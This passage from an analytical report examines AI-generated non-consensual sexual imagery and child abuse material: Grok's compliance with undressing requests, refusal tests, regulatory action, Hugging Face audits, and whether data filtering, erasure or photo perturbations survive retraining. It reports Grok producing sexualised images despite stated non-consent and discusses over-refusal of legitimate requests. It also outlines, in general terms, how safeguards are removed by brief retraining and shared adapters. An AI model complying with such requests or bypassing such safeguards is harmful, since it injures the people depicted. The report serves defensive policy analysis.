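Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, reached a similar view of 4chan from text alone. They analysed 282,154 posts written on another of its boards between June and November 2025. Of users' requests for resources, 75% were for things that would let them make images independently. But the hosted chatbot Grok accounted for 12.9% of all mentions of models, so even this fairly technical community discussed hosted tools.

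The same researchers found a different pattern on Reddit. In six forums about sexual AI content, 3,683 of 78,308 posts and comments named one of 54 commercial nudify apps, often as advertising. The undressing model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times there but only 18 times on Reddit. ISD saw a similar difference between 4chan, where links led mostly to guides and open-source software, and X, where it found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudify sites. A researcher who studied only 4chan would conclude that open-weight models dominate, while one who studied only X or Reddit would probably conclude that nudify services do.

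Someone who loses access to a nudify site and turns to strangers on 4chan will quite likely get nothing. Cui and colleagues matched only 22.6% of requests to a result, though they probably missed some because they searched for the same face or name later in the thread. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies on the board they studied, and found that 62 of 17,702 requests for an image got an answer.

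Some people who lack the skill to make the images themselves seem to learn it. Of 172 makers who posted under a name, 71 had started out on the board in another role, and 40 of those had earlier exchanged messages with someone who taught or shared tools. This does not prove that the teaching made the difference, and the count leaves out anonymous posts, which made up over 95% of the total.

People can also pay an individual to make the images. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* reports 593 listings for AI sexual content on a large freelance marketplace, 82.8% of which offered features that could produce deepfakes. Some sellers would train a custom model for the buyer. These commissions don't fit neatly into any of the three routes, because the buyer may never know whether the seller used a nudify service, a hosted model or a model on a home computer.

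### Hosted models and the problem of comparison

The 4chan collection comes to just under 600 items a day. Cui and colleagues cite a campaign group's estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or more than 270,000 a day. The two numbers are not comparable, because "sexualised" covers more than nudity and the 4chan figure includes only what people chose to post on one board. Still, the gap is so wide that a tool ban limited to self-described nudify services would have missed a very large source of abusive images.

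ISD found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked the chatbot Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from late December to 11 January. People still posted over 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, after X had added restrictions and Grok seemed to have stopped complying. The count doesn't show how many images Grok made, and the search could not cover requests typed into the chatbot privately.

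Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases on 4chan of users getting around the restrictions of a hosted general-purpose tool. This could be because the restrictions work, or because people who run open-weight models at home don't need to get around them.

### Sexual images of children

The main British source on CSAM is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline that finds such material online and works to remove it. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reports that videos rose from 13 to 3,443. That is more than the total increase, so the number of images fell.

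The latest figures, from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), show that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The comparison evidently leaves out videos, and 2025 was a low year. If the IWF counted in the same way throughout, the 2024 total was about 7,000, almost all of it still images, so the number of stills fell by around a third in 2025. Even so, the pace in 2026 is well above that of 2024.

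These figures count images that analysts found and assessed. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that one child may appear many times, and that some makers produce large sets showing the same child. Pictures that stay on the maker's computer or in a private chat may never reach the IWF.

Children's reports come closer to a count of victims. In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of images the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these reports could involve AI, a nudify tool or other kinds of image editing.

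The IWF figures don't show how much of the material came from each kind of tool. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that people make it by altering existing abuse images or by typing simple prompts. Either method could involve a nudify service, a poorly protected hosted model or an open-weight model run at home. A change in the IWF's count after a ban would therefore not show whether the ban had worked.

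The American figure better indicates how people make these images. Medeiros and colleagues note that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which handles reports of suspected abuse material in the US, received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users trying to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts. Normally only the company that runs a model, or a platform that offers it, can see what a user uploads or types, so most of these reports presumably concern hosted tools whose providers look for such attempts and report them. A person using an open-weight model offline leaves no record with a provider, and an anonymous nudify operator has little reason to report its own customers.

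The number of reports also depends on how hard companies look, so a provider that improves its detection will report more attempts even if its users' behavior doesn't change. A report can also concern a request that the model refused, in which case no image was made.

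## How well do refusals in hosted models hold?

Refusals in hosted models hold well against plain requests if the provider wants them to. In early 2026, nine Reuters reporters asked xAI's chatbot Grok for sexualised versions of photos, often warning it that the person shown had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok complied with most requests. According to the security company Malwarebytes, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical ones. All four companies control their own models and can install the same kinds of safeguard, so much of the difference probably reflects what each chose to allow.

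It is less clear how well refusals hold against someone who keeps trying.

### The layers of a hosted system

A provider can start by filtering the training data. It can find known CSAM by comparing files with databases of digital fingerprints, and remove other nudity with a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. A model trained without nude pictures draws them badly, however a user phrases the request. But a model can combine things it learned separately, so removing every abuse image is not enough if the data still includes both nude adults and ordinary pictures of children. Filtering also doesn't protect any particular victim, because the user supplies the victim's photo.

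A company that sells sexual images has a reason to leave nudity in its training data, and outsiders can rarely check what that data contains. TechSpot reports that in August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for producing sexual content, which fit Musk's promotion of Grok as a less restricted chatbot. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reported that a survivor alleged in September 2026 that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images".

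A developer can train a model to refuse by giving it many requests paired with suitable responses, until it declines similar ones. This works best on requests that resemble the examples, and less well on unusual wording or a series of requests that each seem harmless. *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh's article for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, notes that Reddit users have posted tips for getting non-consensual images out of general-purpose chatbots. A provider can read the same tips and retrain its model, but only after somebody has found the gap.

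Separate programs can also check the request and the uploaded photo before the model generates anything. They can block sexual terms, match the photo against known abuse images, and estimate whether it shows a child. Age estimates are least reliable for older teenagers and young-looking adults. An ordinary portrait of a clothed adult rightly passes every check on the photo, so the provider has to judge the photo and the request together.

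An output check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Clever wording in the prompt doesn't help much, because the classifier examines only the picture. But classifiers make mistakes, and these add up on a large service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used a classifier to count sexualised images that Grok had made. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed images in one figure, was 95%. If the two kinds of error were equally common, an output filter of that quality would let through about 150,000 of every 3 million sexualised images. A stricter filter would miss fewer of them but block more innocent pictures.

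Finally, a provider can monitor accounts and act on reports. This layer can stop a persistent user whose requests the other layers treat as unrelated, and it can lead to prosecution. Masnick and Bode, of the news site Techdirt, write that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house NCMEC. But according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, NCMEC has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lacked key information and were of no use.

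Victims' reports come later still, after somebody has seen the image. For *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, Ornelas (2026) interviewed a journalist in Rio de Janeiro after more than 20 accounts had targeted her with fake nudes. X removed the pictures when she reported them, but many of the accounts were bots or throwaways, and she could not trace the people behind them. An AlgorithmWatch manager told Ornelas that some reported accounts disappeared from X for a while and then came back.

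Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. If refusal training misses one abusive request in ten and the output check misses one bad picture in twenty, only one abusive request in 200 gets through, provided the two layers fail independently, which they often don't. If a company's rules allow a picture of a colleague in a transparent bikini, every layer will pass it, and another layer that enforces the same rules won't help.

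### Consent is not in the picture

A beach photo looks the same whether the user is the woman in it, has her permission, or found it on her profile. No classifier, however accurate, can tell these cases apart, because they differ in who the user is and whether she consented.

Some providers take the user's word that the person pictured has consented, as nudify sites do with their tick boxes. A provider could instead demand proof, for example by checking that person's identity and asking her to confirm. That might be practical for a specialist adult service with few performers, but it is much harder for a general image editor that handles millions of photos, most of which raise no question of consent.

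The remaining option is to refuse sexual edits of real people whether or not they have agreed. X now describes its policy roughly this way. In a November 2026 statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, it says it built Grok's protections to refuse requests for explicit pictures of real people or of children. Even this rule requires guessing whether the person is real, since a photorealistic picture of an invented person can look just like a photograph.

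A user's prompt can still be useful evidence that consent is missing, but a claim to have consent is weak evidence because anyone can make it falsely. A user who says that the person depicted would be horrified has given the provider a very good reason to refuse, and a chatbot that can follow an editing instruction can also understand that statement.

### What Grok allowed

When the episode began, xAI owned both Grok and the social network X, where Grok had a public account. Users could ask Grok to alter someone's photo, and it posted the result publicly, where the person in the photo could see it too. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click.

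Grok usually refused to show full nudity but would put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users quickly learned where the limit was. CCDH's examples include images of people in transparent bikinis and women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape.

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the sharpest rise in images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

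xAI seems to have had very few people working on this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### How many images?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. Its classifier marked 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. That share implies about 3 million such images over the whole period, or 190 a minute.

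To count images of children, CCDH used an AI-assisted search and then had people check whether the person shown was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. The sample is large enough that sampling error hardly affects the estimate of 3 million.

CCDH's definition matters much more. It covers images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images with sexual poses or fluids. CCDH did not collect the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell how many images showed people who had not consented, how many began as sexual photos, or how many showed nobody real. Vergnolle's claim that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images goes further than this evidence. A picture of a child in swimwear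 fits CCDH's definition but may not legally be CSAM, and 23,000 is the middle of the estimate, not the minimum.

Conger and colleagues used a different method and got a lower estimate. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud (2026) had earlier examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 81% of those people appeared to be women.

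Although these studies used different dates, definitions and software, they all found that such images made up a very large share of what Grok was posting. None of them shows how many women were victims. They also cover only what Grok posted in public, because nobody outside the company could sample what people made in Grok's own app.

X had been reluctant to give researchers bulk access even to public material. Marsh writes that in June 2025 the company rejected AlgorithmWatch's request for data on nudify tools, with the same standard reply other applicants had received. Later that year the European Commission fined X €120 million for several offences, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

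### The restrictions, and what still worked

X first limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to CCDH. The number of images fell considerably. Subscribers could still undress people in images, but the restriction removed casual users and left the company with payment details for the remaining users.

On 14 January X went further and said the Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user, including subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked some image generation country by country. Just over a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

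The new rule did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also noted reports that the standalone app was still producing images that undressed real people. So for at least part of January, xAI evidently had a way to refuse these requests but used it in some places and not others.

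Reuters then tested how the restrictions worked in practice. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests after X had announced the changes. Malwarebytes gives the totals:

| Round | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second, five days later | 43 | 29 | 67% |

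In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the picture. In the second round, Grok still produced images after reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. The reporters did not need to disguise what they wanted. The success rate was lower in the second round, but with so few requests the difference could easily be due to chance.

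Evidence from later in the year is less complete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The company had not removed the pictures, but the finding doesn't show when users made them, and some could date from before the new rules.

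Two accounts of a September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection disagree about Grok. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, writes that the centre found Grok still generating banned content. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, a Hungarian article on the same findings, presents Grok as under tighter control and the material users post on X as the continuing problem. Both could be partly right if Grok now produces far fewer such images but still produces some.

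In its November statement, X blamed users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly to tighten them. That description may fit some of the people who made CSAM, but it doesn't fit the events of early January, when a short public request was enough, or the Reuters test, in which reporters openly described the harm.

A single company opened access to this capability and then closed much of it within about two and a half weeks. Because it controlled the model, it did not have to wait for a court, a regulator or a technical breakthrough. But it can loosen the rules again just as fast, and the people in the photos have no say in that. Sexualised images also drew attention to X, so a provider's commercial interest does not always favour strict safeguards.

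### What regulators and courts have done

Officials reacted within days. In early January a European Commission spokesman called the output "illegal" and "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). Formal decisions have taken much longer, and the two main European investigations of X have not produced one.

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act limited what it could investigate, because the Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and then the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's January restrictions had not covered.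 The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI the same day, and can examine how the companies built Grok as well as how people used it.

Ofcom was still investigating X in October and had not yet issued even a provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator had found a different fault during the investigation, which let some accounts see pornography without an age check. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

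The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It is investigating whether X did this properly before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who treats the case as unresolved on 3 December, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM on the platform a "low risk item". If a company can leave a product out of its own risk assessment, the assessment offers little protection against it.

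EU negotiators agreed on 7 May to ban nudification, and Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban directly to the Grok scandal. A large share of the images CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear, and the ban does not cover those unless they show intimate parts or sexual activity. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce the existing one. On the evidence so far, she has a point about X, but the ban also covers chatbots and apps that are not part of a large platform.

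Other authorities have made more progress. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit raided X's offices there in early February. That inquiry began well before the Grok episode, and the suspected offences include complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

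According to the same article, 37 American state attorneys general had acted against xAI by early February, mostly by signing an open letter. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that it misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Victims, including three teenagers in Tennessee, have also sued. In July, xAI sued a user, accusing him of making CSAM with Grok.

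No court has yet decided how much of this xAI is responsible for. According to Clubic, SpaceX put its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. A sum of that size may influence other providers of hosted models even if SpaceX ends up paying less.

### Are other hosted models better?

The Reuters comparison suggests that some hosted models' refusals hold. The systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the requests that Grok had accepted and warned users against making non-consensual content. The reporters used identical wording, so the difference was not due to Grok receiving milder requests.

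But this was an easy test for a careful provider. The reporters deliberately described real abuse, so a system could refuse because of the stated harm without recognising what was wrong with the edit itself. Someone who wants such a picture would normally not mention the abuse. The published totals also don't show how the other three systems would respond to someone who rephrased the request over an evening, or who asked for something only slightly revealing. The result is good evidence that systems can refuse openly abusive requests, but weak evidence of how they would handle determined users.

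Smaller hosted products are often much worse at refusing, as Daffalla and colleagues found with face-swap apps and AI Forensics found with image editors. Hosting a model gives a company the chance to intervene, but many companies don't seem to take it.

### What strict refusals cost

A provider could prevent nearly all of this by refusing every request that involves a person's body. But it would then also refuse a surgeon who wants to illustrate the result of a mastectomy, a painter working from a nude model, a shop showing its swimwear on a customer, and an adult editing her own pictures. The EU ban allows virtual try-on and medical simulation but doesn't require providers to offer them. A company that risks a large fine for fulfilling a prohibited request, but only a lost customer for refusing a legitimate one, will probably refuse too much.

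X's January rule blocks pictures of real people in bikinis, even when a user wants to see herself in one. This is a fairly mild example, since most people could live without that function. The rule applies whether or not the person pictured agreed, which makes it simple to enforce but unfair to those who did.

The share of a filter's refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how many of the requests it sees are abusive. Before the late-December surge, Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day on X. Suppose that one request in a thousand was abusive, and that a filter caught all of those but also refused 2% of the harmless ones. It would block 35 abusive requests a day and about 700 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals would be mistaken. In early January, when most of the images were sexualised, nearly all of the same filter's refusals would have been correct. A provider that tightens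 its filters in a crisis may therefore need to adjust them afterwards.

Every request in the Reuters test deserved a refusal, so the test can't show whether the systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta block abuse without refusing too many legitimate requests. A system that refused to edit any photo of a person would have got the same perfect result. To measure how often a system refuses legitimate requests, a tester would have to include some that resemble abusive ones, such as a patient's question about reconstructive surgery with her own photo attached, and count the refusals.

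Asking for proof of consent would let more of these uses through, but much of the resulting risk would fall on sex workers. Ornelas notes that platforms usually ask victims for identifying information before taking an image down, which can expose sex workers who keep their legal names private. An image editor that required identity documents for nude pictures would create the same danger for adults altering their own work, and a leak of its records could be worse than the original problem.

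Strict refusals are much easier to justify for edits that undress real people than for nudity in general. When a user uploads a photo of a real person and asks for less clothing, a wrong refusal leaves the user without a picture, while a wrong acceptance harms someone who didn't consent, so refusing nearly all such edits seems worthwhile. A blanket ban on nudity would also block anatomy drawings and nudes of invented adults. These images show no identifiable person, so blocking them would account for most of the ban's drawbacks and prevent little of the abuse that these laws address.

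## What remains possible once model weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the file can generate nearly any image the model can produce. With a little cheap retraining, they can also generate images the model couldn't produce when it was released. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the models and by changing the photos that people post online. So far, neither approach would stop a determined person, although some safeguards make it harder for everyone else.

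### Which safeguards survive a download

Public weights retain the effects of data filtering and refusal training, but none of a hosted provider's other safeguards. Someone who runs the model at home can leave out the separate programs that check requests and pictures, and has no account that a provider could close.

Refusal training is also fairly easy to undo. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves in place most of what the model has learned about bodies and clothing. Someone with the weights can privately reverse the change by training the model further on a small set of examples in which it complies.

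The developer also can no longer correct mistakes in the released model. It can only publish a better version, and people who prefer the old one will keep it. Platforms can delete the files they host, but that doesn't remove copies people already have.

### Adapters, and the people they depict

Training a large image model from scratch takes tens of thousands of hours of processor time. Modifying an existing one to add a kind of content or one person's likeness usually takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiments, adding a kind of content took 16 minutes and adding a person's likeness took 36. Only one person has to do this, since anyone else can download the finished adapter from a model-sharing platform.

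*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) examined models made to depict real people on two of the largest such platforms. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper, the study used the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of downloadable models. Of those made to depict real people, 96% targeted women. Many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which the platforms' terms prohibited.

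Ding and colleagues, citing this study, write of tens of thousands of variants designed to produce NCII. That is probably a slight overstatement, since a model of an actress's face is not necessarily meant for sexual images, and only some of the makers signalled that purpose. But a likeness adapter works as well for a nude picture as for a film poster, so we can infer little from the maker's purpose about how other people used the file.

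When pressure from payment firms led one of the two platforms to ban models of real people, users moved thousands of them to the other, Hugging Face. 404 Media found that many of the copies had names so generic that nobody could tell from their pages whom they depicted. Anyone who repeated the study by reading names and tags would miss these copies and might conclude that the problem had shrunk.

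Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the platform that were made for generating pornographic images of female celebrities and had explicit file names. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibited sexual content without explicit consent. Because the file names made the models' purpose clear, the platform could have removed them without any new technology.

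### The Hugging Face audit

Hugging Face stores models and also offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model in the browser, usually for free and with nothing to install. In July 2026 the platform had about 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models. A Space gives an open-weight model much of the convenience of a nudify site. AI Forensics used Spaces for the audit in which seven of nine models undressed a figure on request.

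The nine models were those behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in the platform's default search on 25 June. Each got one plain request, which isn't enough to tell how often a model complies or whether the other two would have complied after more attempts. Nine models are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole platform. Still, the seven complied without retraining, an adapter or clever wording, so any safeguards their developers had built in failed at the first attempt.

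A second part of the audit covered the software around the models. AI Forensics collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to review the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the generated picture, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded photo.

The 3% is the share of tools whose developers had written a check into their code. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* wrongly treats it as the share on which Hugging Face enforces its own policy. The method would miss a safeguard inside the model. It also counts harmless tools that could never produce a nude picture, whose developers had little reason to add a check. The language model may also have misread some of the code, as AI Forensics acknowledges.

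The researchers then tried to find out what people ask for. They put up image-editing Spaces of their own that only recorded requests and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI classifier, which they checked by hand on a sample, gave these results:

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
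| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women made up 95% of the people in the second row. Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable, which fits the earlier finding that most requests on 4chan were for pictures of people who aren't celebrities. AI Forensics could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

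It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound for such tools, though AI Forensics considers it one because it didn't advertise its Spaces as sexual. A user who gets an error message may rephrase the request and try again, and someone whom ChatGPT has just refused has more reason to look for an obscure tool than someone who wants to remove a background. Either would raise the sexual share. AI Forensics recorded no accounts or addresses, so it can't tell whether 1,081 requests came from 800 people or 80. The experiment does show that people were already using general image editors for sexual requests without any prompting from the sites.

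AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of its feedback. The company replied publicly in brief comments to the magazine WIRED, which Senator Margaret Hassan cites in her July letter for the Joint Economic Committee. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on this. It also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried, and how many such tools it had found and removed.

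The claim is partly reasonable, because a Space can contain almost any program and no single filter could handle the inputs and outputs of 1.5 million different ones. But the platform could require a check in tools that edit pictures of people, starting with the most popular, and test each tool with a request like the one AI Forensics used. The few developers who had added a check mostly relied on a ready-made one that came with a well-known open model.

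Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

### Keeping the ability out of the model

Moderating Spaces does nothing about a model that someone has already downloaded, so protection for that model has to be in the weights. The most thorough method is to remove certain pictures before training, so the model never learns from them.

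To make CSAM, a model has to combine a child with sexual content, so a developer can try to remove either from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues were the first to test whether removing pictures of children works.

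They first compared more than 20 automatic filters for finding children in captioned pictures. The best one caught 93.9% of the pictures with children, but also flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. If 7% of a billion pictures showed children, even this filter would leave more than 4 million pictures of children in the training data.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections, one with 2.3 million pictures and the other with 34.3 million. Testing for CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they tested for pictures of a child wearing glasses. The glasses stood in for sexual content because a filtered model could still learn about them from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each result showed a child with glasses.

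The study measures difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With the filtered models, a user needed 12 attempts for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger, so roughly 22% and 28% of attempts succeeded. An automatic search for better wording reduced the numbers to 9 and 7, which would take about a minute at a few seconds per picture.

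The filter had a bigger effect on how old the children looked. Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be about 15 on average, more than seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. This gives young children some protection, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Sixteen minutes of retraining removed most of the limited protection that filtering had provided. The retrained model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model for the smaller collection and no more for the larger. The age difference fell to around three years. When the researchers taught the models the likeness of a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, though only five people rated those pictures.

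A better filter would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested an existing open-weight model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they retrained the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 results showed the character wearing glasses. The character's name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled. After somewhat more retraining, 85 of 100 results showed the character wearing glasses.

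Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. This is right for users prepared to retrain the model or find an adapter, but filtering does give some protection against a person who types one request and gives up. Filtering could also matter legally, because a question under the EU ban is whether users need a "significant technical modification" to get the forbidden picture.

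Their models were small by commercial standards and used an older design. The researchers expect filtering to work less well on larger collections, since more pictures of children slip through and the models get better at combining learned concepts. Their results on the two collections they compared fit that expectation. Glasses may not be a fair substitute for sexual content, because they are a small addition to a picture, while undressing someone changes most of it. The real combination may therefore be harder for a filtered model to produce, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle this.

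Removing nudity instead has a mixed record. The second generation of one popular open-weight model was trained without the pictures that a classifier had scored as most explicit, but other researchers later found that it still produced sexual content. Sexual conduct is harder to define than childhood, so a filter for it has more borderline cases to misclassify. An earlier team removed every picture of a person and could not get their model to draw people at all, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

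Even narrower filters have side effects. Removing images of children from the training data gave the model trained on the larger collection more trouble drawing a playground, and it made the filtered models less likely to draw a young woman when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". A developer who competes on quality will notice these losses, and most users will never see the protection that the filters provide.

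### Changing a finished model

Filtering the training data can't change a model that already exists. Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative that modifies the finished model. The developer briefly retrains it so that a request for the unwanted subject, such as nudity, produces a picture of something else, while trying to preserve all its other abilities. Because the change is in the parameters, a home user can't just leave it out as they could a separate filter.

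Erasure, though, can offer only limited protection against retraining. At best it produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen the subject, and the Pokémon experiment showed how quickly such a model can learn a new subject. An erased model may be even easier to retrain, since some of its earlier knowledge could remain in the parameters. Creţu and colleagues did not test erasure, so this is an inference from their results. The inference is fairly safe for nudity, because pictures of nude adults are legal and easy to find.

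Tamper-resistant training tries to stop users from restoring a forbidden ability by retraining the model. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates such attempts and adjusts the parameters so that the retraining makes little progress or damages the model's other abilities. The developer can only simulate the kinds of retraining it has thought of, and users can try others, including methods invented years after the release.

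Creţu and colleagues suggest judging any such defence by the time an abuser needs, which is the time to retrain the model plus the time per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. A hosted provider that doesn't let customers retrain its model can concentrate on making the number of attempts very large. To protect an open-weight model, a developer would have to make retraining it take about as much effort as building a new model from scratch.

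Existing methods of retraining are very far from that. If a defence made retraining 100 times slower, the 16 minutes in the experiment would become about 27 hours. Many people would give up, but one patient person could finish over a weekend and share the adapter. Tamper resistance would therefore have to be extremely strong to stop skilled users, although weaker resistance could still reduce the number of people who make adapters.

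### Protecting the photo instead

People can also try to protect their own pictures. Several research groups have developed software that adds a faint pattern to a photo before its owner posts it. The pattern is meant to go unnoticed by people but disrupt an image model enough to ruin any later edit. This approach is attractive because it needs no cooperation from the model's developer, the nudify site or the abuser.

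*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods against AI undressing, which their developers had not done. Earlier tests had mostly used harmless edits, such as changing the background, and had measured how much the pixels in the edited picture changed. That turned out to have almost no relation to whether the picture showed nudity, and the two usual measures had correlations of −0.16 and −0.18 with actual protection.

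The researchers created 648 pictures of fictional clothed adults, protected the pictures with each method, and then had an open-weight model try to undress the people in them. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant software found no nudity or exposed skin. One method scored 0.951, compared with 0.489 for unprotected pictures, but only when the protection was tailored to the exact area that was later edited. The owner of a photo can't know in advance which area an abuser will edit.

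When the two areas differed, scores were 0.40 or lower, except for one method that left visible noise on the photo. Routine processing, which common editing software applies by default, weakened even the best result. The mildest form lowered the score to 0.739, still much better than the 0.146 for unprotected pictures under the same conditions, and the strongest form lowered it to 0.283.

The main score may not capture a partial benefit. With three of the four methods, face-recognition software was much worse at identifying the person in the edited picture, and a fake nude does a woman less harm if nobody can connect it to her. But patterns designed to confuse software can easily fool a face-recognition program while her classmates can still recognize her. Qiwei and colleagues don't consider a distorted face sufficient protection if the body is still nude.

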